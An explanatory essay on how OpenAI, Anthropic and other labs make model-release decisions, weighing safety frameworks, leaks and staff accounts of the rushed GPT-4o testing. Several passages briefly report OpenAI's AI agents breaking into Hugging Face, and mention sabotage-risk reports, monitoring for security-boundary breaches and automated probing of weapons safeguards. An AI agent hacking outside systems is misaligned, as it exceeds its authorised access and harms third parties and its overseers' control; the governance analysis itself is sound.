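# How AI Companies Decide to Release Models: The Evidence and How Far It Can Be Trusted

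## What a release decision is and how evidence about one can be judged

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train some of the most capable general-purpose AI models. In a release decision, people inside the company choose whether to offer a finished model to outsiders and, if so, when, to whom and with what safeguards. Since about 2023, companies have published rules for these decisions, usually in a document called a safety framework, which describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and what protections a release needs. It is harder to find out whether the people who decide follow these rules, because they meet in private and no outsider has a full record of any such meeting.

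Outsiders have only recently come close to seeing how a company makes release decisions. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and OpenAI could redact the report. The three studied the agents' behaviour, mostly over a single week, not how executives decide on launches.

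In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four research groups work inside the company as assessors. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases choose which staff they speak to. Huo's NPR story, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale: "Nobody has access to internal Slack," the staff messaging tool. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees and that it expects the arrangement to deepen. The blogger thezvi reproduced the terms for one of the groups, Apollo Research, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines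 to attest, Apollo may say so. The assessors are there to study models and safeguards, so outsiders who want to understand a release decision have to rely on the evidence it leaves.

### From candidate model to public access

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the steps of a release decision in enough detail to serve as the example. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting it, so some of the names below may change. The order of the steps probably will not change, and other companies probably follow much the same order.

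Training produces a series of saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, and a launch begins when someone picks one as a candidate for release. Employees may already be using it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves on. Work before release produces training logs and staff messages, but almost none of these reach the public, and a model that stays inside the company may leave no public trace.

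OpenAI then runs automated evaluations, choosing in advance the scores that suggest a model may have crossed a danger threshold. It can add "deep dives", such as probing by human experts or studies in a biology laboratory. The framework has two thresholds. At "High", a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At "Critical", it opens a new route to such harm. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The tests produce dated result files and a summary called the Capabilities Report. Some of this information becomes public. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, after earlier saying only that it might.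 Outside testers have their own records, though OpenAI attaches confidentiality and publication terms to their work.

The next step is internal review, which at OpenAI is done by the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across the company. The SAG reads the Capabilities Report and, if the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways harm could occur, the evidence for each protection and the remaining risk. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose other conditions. OpenAI promises to document the reports, the SAG's decision and its reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. The record of the decision and reasoning would be the most useful document in the process for an outsider. The summaries matter when an employee talks to a reporter, because someone who took no part in the review may still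 have read a fair account of it.

At OpenAI, "the CEO or a person designated by them" signs off on a release. This step may leave very little evidence, perhaps only a line in an e-mail or a remark in a meeting. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it writes that account for the public and reserves the right to redact or summarise parts of it.

The most visible evidence of a release decision is the announcement, usually a blog post and a system card, which is the document where a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. Anyone can check their dates. But the company already knows the outcome when it finishes these documents, so they are better evidence of which tests it chose to report than of how it debated the decision.

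Access comes last, and companies often widen it in stages. A launch may start with a few selected customers and reach ordinary subscribers later. OpenAI lists gradual release to wider groups, along with identity checks, among its possible safeguards. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story, reported that some people would go further, keeping the strongest models inside the companies and letting outsiders reach them only through products for business, science or mathematics. When access is staged, customers can provide evidence about the release because they know when they got access and what they could do. One launch can also have several release dates, so a claim that the tests finished "before release" is ambiguous unless the date is given.

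### Who may decide and who does

Formal authority is the power that a company's written rules give someone to approve or stop a release. It can differ from the decision as practised, meaning who actually decided, when, and on what information. For example, a chief executive may sign off on a release that staff settled weeks earlier. A reviewer with no veto may stop a launch because nobody wants to overrule her. A board may have a veto but hear of the launch too late to use it.

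People often run together several questions about a launch: who decided, when they fixed the date, what the decider knew, whether anyone could have said no, and whether anyone did. OpenAI's written rules answer only some of these. Under its Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group advises and "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'"; leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without it. The board can reverse a decision. These rules establish who could say no, but not whether anyone ever has. The framework also has no rule on when leaders may pick a launch date. They must have the tests done before deployment, but they could announce a date before then and still comply.

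Setting a release date early counts against a company only if a bad result could not have changed the date. Good evidence about one part of a release decision may be irrelevant to another. For example, staff accounts of OpenAI's GPT-4o launch in 2024 are mostly about the date, while the disputes over the Deployment Safety Board, a review body that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, are about whether review took place as it should have and what OpenAI's directors knew.

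Even the formal side is sometimes in doubt. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. An organisation chart would not settle the matter, because a team can keep its name but lose its work, or the reverse. OpenAI's own descriptions of its review process also differ. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG reviews the reports for every deployment in scope, but in the November 2026 account, the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG. The rule may have become looser, or the account may just be less carefully worded.

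*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that many organisations adopt formal structures because society expects them to, and that doing so brings legitimacy, resources and better prospects of survival. Meyer and Rowan found that these structures become "decoupled" from daily work, and that "a logic of confidence and good faith" takes the place of inspection. A safety framework could work this way, reassuring governments and customers whether or not anyone consults it on the day of a launch. But Meyer and Rowan contrasted such organisations with those shaped mainly by technical production, and an AI company has features of both. Their theory is a reason to check whether a company followed its rules at each launch, but not to assume that published rules are for show.

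### Testing a source

The first criterion for judging a source is how close the person was to the event, and who was closest depends on the question. The chief executive is the best witness to why he approved the release, but an engineer who ran the evaluations is a better witness to when they finished. Someone who heard about both secondhand is a poor witness to either.

Evidence is also more reliable if it was recorded at the time, because a record such as an e-mail stays fixed, while people often adjust their memories to fit how a launch turned out, often without meaning to. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). If OpenAI does this, it will produce a new set of dated records. Such records can still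 be slanted, because people sometimes write them with a later reader, such as a lawyer, in mind.

Any source on a release decision may have a motive for what it says. A company wants customers and regulators to think it careful, and Anthropic, now a listed company, also has shareholders to consider. An employee may hope to slow a launch or settle a score. A plaintiff wants to win. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general alleged an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. Such motives don't make a claim false, but they are a reason to give extra weight to an admission against the speaker's own interest. OpenAI's statement that it held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model is partly such an admission, because a shelved product brings in no revenue, though holding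 it back may also give the company a reputation for restraint.

The penalty for making false statements varies widely. A witness who lies in a deposition (sworn testimony taken before a trial) risks prosecution. An anonymous source who exaggerates risks losing the reporter's trust, and perhaps their job if their employer identifies them. A company that publishes a misleading blog post may face no penalty unless a court or regulator gets involved.

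Selection concerns who chose the material that reached the public, and what they chose it from. Lawyers pick the e-mails that help their side, and reporters pick quotations. A company selects testimony in advance when it decides which employees an assessor may meet.

The remaining test is whether the sources are independent, meaning that they do not derive from the same person or document. Readers get this test wrong more easily than the others.

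### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose we want to know whether a company's leaders set a launch date before they had the safety results, and we initially think there is a 50% chance that they did. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose also that a staff complaint surfaces in 60% of launches where leaders set the date first, and in 30% of other launches. Complaints surface in those other launches because staff complain about other things and are sometimes mistaken.

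Now a complaint surfaces. Picture 200 launches, 100 of each kind. The launches with an early date produce 60 complaints and the others produce 30, so 60 of the 90 complaints come from launches with an early date. The probability has risen from 50% to 67%. In terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × (0.60 ÷ 0.30) = 1 × 2 = 2 to 1

Suppose the story runs in three articles that all rely on the same people. Once those people have talked, other outlets will pick up the story about as readily whether or not it is true, so the extra articles don't change the odds and the probability stays at 67%. Three independent complaints would each double the odds, raising them from even to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%.

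The complaints in this calculation are independent only if, given the truth about the date, one complaint makes the next no more likely. Complaints from three colleagues who read the same alarming memo are not independent, even if the colleagues have never met. If a second complainant had relied mostly on the first one's memo, the new complaint might multiply the odds by 1.2 instead of 2, giving a probability of about 71%.

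Mills's story is a real case. She reported in November 2026, from more than two dozen sources, that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be safely released. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* and Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* then repeated the claims and credited Axios, so the three articles count as one report. It is harder to judge how far Mills's sources corroborate one another. Because they are anonymous, readers cannot tell whether they witnessed many separate arguments or are all describing the same few. The companies' replies help somewhat, because the spokespeople Mills quoted talked about new safety requirements and delays and did not dispute that staff were having the argument.

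The weak point of any such calculation is the 60% and 30% figures, because nobody outside the companies knows the real ones. If complaints surfaced in 60% of launches of both kinds, a complaint would be no evidence about the date. The calculation still shows how hearing a claim three times differs from having three reasons to believe it.

### Why nobody can count bad launches from leaks

We can't estimate how often launches go wrong by counting leaks, because people don't contact reporters about launches that go smoothly.

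In another invented case, a company makes 40 launches, and accurate leaks reveal that 6 of them went badly. If every bad launch leaks, there were 6 bad launches, or 15%. If half of them leak, there were 12, or 30%. If only one in five leaks, there were 30, or 75%. The same six news stories are consistent with all three rates, so a reader can't use them to work out which is right. The fact that every leaked launch went badly doesn't help, because only bad launches leak. A rise in leaks from one year to the next is just as hard to interpret, because launches may have got worse, the company may have hired more people, or its staff may have become less afraid to talk.

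Other sources are selective too. METR's researchers went into OpenAI because of a break-in, so their findings cannot be taken as typical of an ordinary week there. A company that holds back a model may announce the decision only when doing so makes it look good. Estimating a rate would require a list of launches compiled without regard to how they went. Release dates come closest to providing one, because they are available for uneventful launches too.

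## Company statements and published decision rules, 2019 to 2026

Until 2023, outsiders learned about release decisions almost entirely from the companies that made them. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first published only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model because, it said, people could use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or produce spam and abusive posts in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

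OpenAI called this a staged release. Anyone can confirm the dates and the sizes of the versions, but OpenAI's reasons are harder to check. Critics at the time suspected that it partly wanted publicity, and the public record doesn't show how much that mattered. OpenAI hadn't said in advance how much misuse would lead it to withhold the full model, so a reader in November could not tell whether the full release had ever been in doubt.

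Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a more specific account of GPT-4, which the company released in March 2023. In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee that May, he said OpenAI had spent "more than 6 months evaluating, testing, and improving" the model before making it public (Altman, 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). The statement deserves more weight than a blog post because a witness who knowingly misleads Congress risks prosecution.

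The figure is probably right, since OpenAI has said that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its launch. But the phrase covers three activities, one of which is ordinary product work. Altman explained that OpenAI's main method of shaping the model, training it on people's feedback, was meant to make it both safer and more useful. His sentence would still be true if engineers had spent five months on that training and one month testing for dangers. He also described the nonprofit Alignment Research Center's evaluation of GPT-4's ability to act on its own as "preliminary".

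The testimony is less informative about who had authority over releases. Altman told the senators that a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, that most of its directors were independent, and that Microsoft had no board seat and did not control OpenAI. This does not show who approved GPT-4 or whether a bad test result could have delayed its release. OpenAI and Microsoft shared the Deployment Safety Board, whose work later became a subject of litigation.

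### The first written rules

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect in September 2023 and let outsiders compare a launch with what the company had promised beforehand. Anthropic's retrospective in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the original policy's promises as "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. The company grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

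Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated the policy's central promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Under the 2.x versions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgement on whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. The board had to approve changes to the policy.

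OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and could release a model only if the rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI governance documents, lists 18 December as the date of both proposal and enactment. A company can adopt or change such a rule without anyone else's consent.

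Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) highlighted the clause that drew the most attention, which let the board hold back a model even after management had judged it safe. A month earlier, the directors had dismissed Altman, who returned within days. The clause may have added little formal power, since a board that can dismiss a chief executive can presumably also stop a product. Creating the Safety Advisory Group was a more practical change, because directors can make little use of a veto if they don't know what the tests found. OpenAI said the group would help both leadership and the board prepare for safety decisions.

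Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework defined "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection, and described planned tests to give early warning that a model was approaching one. From February 2025, Google DeepMind could deploy a model that had reached one of these levels only after a corporate governance body judged the written case for its safety adequate. Google gave examples of such bodies, including an AGI Safety Council, but did not specify which one decides, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the right people approved a given launch.

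At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta, xAI and other companies promised to publish frameworks of their own. Meta's framework, published in February 2025, left the decision to a leadership team that could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. xAI, Elon Musk's company, published a draft the same month and a fuller version in August. xAI relied more on numerical limits. For example, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the questions xAI classed as restricted. A numerical limit leaves less to judgement at launch, although the company still chooses the questions.

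### Allowing for rivals

A company that promises to wait may lose customers to one that doesn't, and most of these frameworks make some allowance for this. In its first RSP, Anthropic said it might loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. From October 2024, it said it might also lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that its own model would then add little to the danger. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

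OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might now release a model posing "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The article overstated the contrast with OpenAI's earlier policy, which it described as ruling out anything above "medium risk". That limit applied to the rating after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a dangerous model if protections brought the rating down to medium. In 2025 it replaced the rating with a judgement about whether safeguards had "sufficiently minimized" the risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the new version as setting stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice.

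The rivals clause was new, though, and it has conditions. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has released such a system without comparable safeguards, judge that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly admit that it is lowering them. According to AINews, its safeguards must also stay more protective than the industry norm. The public admission is the most useful condition for outsiders, because any honest use of the clause should leave a record.

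Meta built the comparison into the definition of its highest risk level, which a model reached only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If other tools already made the same harm possible, the model might not qualify, and Meta would not need a separate exception. Under all these clauses, a company could release a model with weaker safeguards than it once promised and still follow its rules. Anyone who accuses it of a breach has to check what its rivals had released by the time the model came out.

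### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it completely rewrote the RSP. The new version, 3.0, dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good evidence that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but those results were also ambiguous. Second, governments had acted slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research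 organisation RAND found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. Instead, it divided the RSP into a list of what it plans to do whatever its competitors do and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which contains goals it describes as public but not binding. Its new Risk Reports assess the overall danger from its models every three to six months, and some must go to outside reviewers, who see them with few or no redactions.

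The argument about impossible requirements has some merit. A company that has promised something it can't do will either break the promise or reinterpret it, and outsiders may learn less from a quiet reinterpretation than from an open rewrite. But a promise to pause is mostly valuable when a company has strong reasons not to pause. Anthropic withdrew its promise before it reached the levels where the promise would have been hardest to keep, and it was open about the timing. Readers of the earlier versions could reasonably have thought the promise was meant for exactly those levels.

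thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduced a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin charged that version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic clarified in April 2026, in version 3.1, that it was still free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. That doesn't answer Calvin, because every company has that freedom and the old policy had taken away the freedom not to pause.

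The later versions did strengthen outside review. According to Anthropic's (2026) log of changes to the policy, version 3.2 gave new powers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can elect some of the company's directors but has no financial stake in it. The Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and must receive regular briefings. The briefings put trustees in a better position to object to a launch, but Anthropic lists no power to stop one in the log. Version 3.3, from May, revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons and changed how Anthropic reports on individual models between Risk Reports.

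### OpenAI's rules after the summer of 2026

OpenAI revised its practices in August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and its own tests of the then-unreleased model Astra. On 7 August it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI also said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's hacking ability before deployment. The article listed persuasion among the dangers OpenAI's framework covers, but OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under the framework in 2025, so press summaries of these documents need checking against the originals.

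Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) described a new OpenAI rule for pausing work. When monitoring software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Many review systems instead let work continue until somebody makes the case for stopping. The rule covers training and testing with tools for OpenAI's stronger models, and all use of Astra with tools, but it does not cover release decisions. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

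OpenAI was slow to publish its new Preparedness Framework, although The Free Press Journal reported that its models were already approaching or crossing thresholds in the existing one, which dated largely from 2023. In late September, OpenAI was also still working on a framework for documenting the safety of training runs. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include an updated Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework.

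OpenAI's safety reviews treat research, internal deployment and release as separate stages, and on 18 November the company explained which protections it relies on at each one. During research it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, and it believes that frontier training should have no live internet access. As more people get access to a model, it relies more on the model's behaviour and on controls in the product. If OpenAI follows this account, it settles some questions that affect a launch months before anyone proposes a date. These decisions may be overseen by the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

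### Who may decide in late 2026

The table below covers OpenAI and Anthropic, whose launches have left the most evidence. It uses the last full Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, and version 3.3 of the RSP, except that Anthropic's entry for who makes the final judgement comes from version 2.2. Anthropic's summaries of its 3.x versions list no change on this point, but version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so that entry is less certain than the others.

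| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group | Staff who assess the risks; outside reviewers examine some Risk Reports |
| Who decides | The chief executive or someone he designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (version 2.2) |
| Who can overrule | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee oversees decisions | The board, through its general authority; the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review |
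| What the company must publish | Its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions allowed | Risk Reports every three to six months, with redactions allowed, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Exceptions | It may lower safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them, subject to conditions | Roadmap goals are not binding; some safeguards are only recommendations to the whole industry |

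At both companies, the people who run the business decide whether to release a model. Others can advise or question them, or reverse their decisions, but no outsider has to agree before a model is released. That may be reasonable, since a company's leaders are responsible for its products, but it makes each release depend on their judgement.

OpenAI and Anthropic each also have a second document, written for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit Californian and European law. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework but may define catastrophic risk differently, and it depends on legal limits on computing power that the Preparedness Framework doesn't use. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reported that the people who can propose changes to it include the head of safety systems,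 the chief information security officer and the general counsel. Calvin's list includes a complaint that Anthropic was the first company to write such a document, and that Anthropic's document is weaker than its RSP and has no binding rules on internal deployment. So when a company claims it complied with its framework, the reader needs to know which one it means.

### What a framework can prove

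Frameworks are good evidence of formal authority because the company wrote the rules and can't easily deny them. If OpenAI released a model rated High without reviewing its safeguards, a critic could quote the company's own rules. Frameworks are much weaker evidence of what happened at a particular launch, partly because their key terms leave much to judgement.

In February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required extra work on the risk of a model pursuing its own goals once the model could automate enough AI research. Anthropic determined that month that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out "requires assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Honest reviewers could have disagreed about the same results, so an outsider can't tell from the rule alone whether Anthropic decided correctly. Anthropic supplemented its judgement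 with a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, a kind of report it had promised when it launched the previous model.

A company can also change a rule shortly before it applies. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP took effect on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning people with access to Anthropic's systems who might steal a model. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The company published the revision and called it minor, and it may have had good technical reasons for the change. But someone who checked Opus 4 only against the rules in force on launch day would not learn that they had just become easier to meet, so it is better to compare a launch with the previous version of the rules as well.

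Companies occasionally report their own breaches. After its first year under the RSP, Anthropic acknowledged several lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It had replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, it hadn't designed the tests to show how much safety margin remained. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and extended the deadline to six months.

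These admissions are credible because they were mildly embarrassing and nobody outside Anthropic could have forced it to make them. But Anthropic did the review itself and chose what to publish. It found only procedural faults, and it responded partly by relaxing the procedure. A company would find it harder to disclose a more serious breach, such as an executive overruling the people who ran the tests, so the absence of one from the published list is only weak evidence that none occurred.

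Refusals to approve a release are even harder to find. A framework describes what should happen when a model fails, but a company has little reason to announce that reviewers rejected a version if engineers fixed it a week later. When OpenAI mentioned holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in November 2026, it identified the decision-maker only as "we". An outsider who saw only approvals could not tell a demanding review from one that approves everything.

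The newer Risk Reports have more detail, but mostly about the models' risks rather than how the company decides to release them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues at length that several dangers are unlikely or that Anthropic is likely to contain them, and it has a section on review before internal deployment. According to thezvi, METR questioned the methods of an Anthropic Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. An outside check like that is useful evidence about the models, but weaker evidence about whether the assessment was finished when executives chose a launch date, or whether they read it.

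### The companies' case that the rules bind

Companies say their published rules change what their staff do. Anthropic's best example is ASL-3. Anthropic called the RSP an "internal forcing function" because making safeguards a condition of launching showed a fast-growing staff that this work was urgent. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company built classifiers, which screen users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It turned them on in May 2025, along with the other ASL-3 protections. Anthropic said that when it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards.

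In this case a rule very probably shaped a launch. Anthropic published the requirement, did the costly engineering, and then released the model with the classifiers in place, where customers encounter them. We would expect that sequence if the rule was binding. Anthropic might have built something similar without the policy, since it would not want its model to help someone poison people, and only its own staff can say how much the rule sped up the work.

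Astra is the best example of OpenAI acting on a rule it had already published. The Preparedness Framework defined Critical ability long before any of the company's models came near it. OpenAI paused work on Astra when it suspected that the model had reached that level, and later confirmed the designation, which required stronger safeguards. Help Net Security reported significant expense and delays to research as OpenAI brought its systems up to the new standard. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quoted Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, who said that until training runs met the requirements "people are unable to proceed with their workloads".

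OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. The designation clearly affected the conditions of the release, but OpenAI had not published an earlier date, so whether it also affected the timing is unknown. The Hugging Face break-in also happened in July, and OpenAI might have tightened security after such an embarrassment even without a framework. Glaese's remark is strong evidence that managers could stop researchers from working, but she was talking about training, and it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI could stop the chief executive from launching.

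Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin with his own list of choices that had hurt the company, including strict filtering of biological questions and a delay to its Mythos model. thezvi, often a critic of Anthropic, agreed that these had hurt it considerably, but thought that other legitimate considerations had left it little choice in several cases. His agreement is stronger evidence of the harm to Anthropic than the company's own word, but a delay made for other reasons would not be evidence that the RSP binds the company.

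Binding rules also need staff who can report a breach. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded its internal reporting channels and added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might violate the RSP. If employees use it, the company will have records of their doubts about its launches, although outsiders may never see them.

The goals in Anthropic's roadmap are weaker constraints, since the company can miss them without breaking the policy, but they are specific enough to check. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. The system had to do at least as well as the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such weaknesses. Anthropic set a deadline of January 2027 and marked the goal complete in October 2026. Anthropic did its own assessment of whether it had met the goal, and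 no launch was conditional on meeting it.

In November 2026 the Swedish news site Techkoll reported that Anthropic had put part of the RSP into effect shortly before its shares went on sale. The article, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), is an AI-written summary of a *Financial Times* story. The part that took effect might require new safeguards on a model, or only new reporting. Until it is clear which part Anthropic activated, the report can't count as a case of a rule changing a launch.

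## Anonymous staff in the press: the GPT-4o launch and shorter testing

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that works with text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024 and built it into ChatGPT. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, published five months earlier. From July 2024, people who knew how the tests had gone described them anonymously to reporters. Outsiders could then compare OpenAI's written procedure with staff accounts of how the company had carried it out.

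### The Washington Post's account

The Washington Post published the first of these stories, and the Sun Journal reprinted it. Three people told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests for catastrophic risks to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Testers fitted the evaluations into a week, although employees complained. Before the testing began, OpenAI had invited staff to a party at one of its San Francisco offices to celebrate the product. One of the three complained that OpenAI had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe to release, and said, "We basically failed at the process."

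The story also contained several facts in OpenAI's favour. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and they complained about how the company treated its new procedure without claiming that it had released a dangerous model. A representative of the Preparedness team, also anonymous, said a week had been enough to complete the tests. He had seen in April that time would be tight, and had agreed a "fallback plan" with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested if the new tests turned up anything alarming. In the weeks before the launch, the team did practice runs and lined up human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to study the results.

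But the representative conceded much of what the critics said. He called the timing "squeezed", said this was "just not the best way to do it", and said the team was rethinking its approach. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, denied that OpenAI had cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful, and said the company would allow more time in future. These concessions are the best evidence in the story, because the representative had helped to plan the tests and had good reason to make the launch look orderly.

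The fallback plan is also the most informative detail about how OpenAI made the decision. Under the plan, a bad result would have changed which version OpenAI released, but apparently not the release date. The Post didn't report what would have counted as alarming or whether all the results would arrive before 13 May, so it's unclear how much protection the plan gave. The party invitation is weaker evidence, because companies often plan a celebration around an expected date and can cancel it. In the replies the Post quoted, OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied sending the invitation.

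The single week was only part of OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published that August, more than 100 outside red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) worked on versions of the model from early March to late June. The earliest started about ten weeks before the launch, and the work continued for about six weeks after it. Held said OpenAI had withheld some multimedia features to continue its safety work, which may explain some of the later testing. The ten weeks of red teaming before the launch don't address the staff's complaint, which was about the Preparedness evaluations.

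### The Wall Street Journal and Fortune

The Wall Street Journal reported on the launch in late September 2024. According to a summary by the technology site Beebom, researchers had nine days for the safety evaluations, worked 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results. Altman wanted the model out before Google's developer conference, I/O. OpenAI judged GPT-4o safe enough to release, but later analysis found that it exceeded the company's own standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's minds or get them to act. OpenAI maintained that the model was safe.

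A few days later, *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reported that multiple sources had independently confirmed parts of this account to Fortune. One source said the safety teams had pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, over the objections of the commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change. According to the sources, OpenAI knew that Google would present new AI features on 14 May, so it chose 13 May to draw attention away from them.

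OpenAI replied that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. That is hard to believe of this launch. The Preparedness representative warned leaders in April that time would be tight, and would have had little reason to do so if readiness alone had set the date. It would also have to be a coincidence that GPT-4o launched the day before Google's conference.

The difference between one week and nine days matters less. Both figures could describe the same period, since a working week plus the weekends on either side is nine days, or the sources may have started counting at different points. The discrepancy is mildly reassuring, because people who were only repeating the Post's story would probably have said a week.

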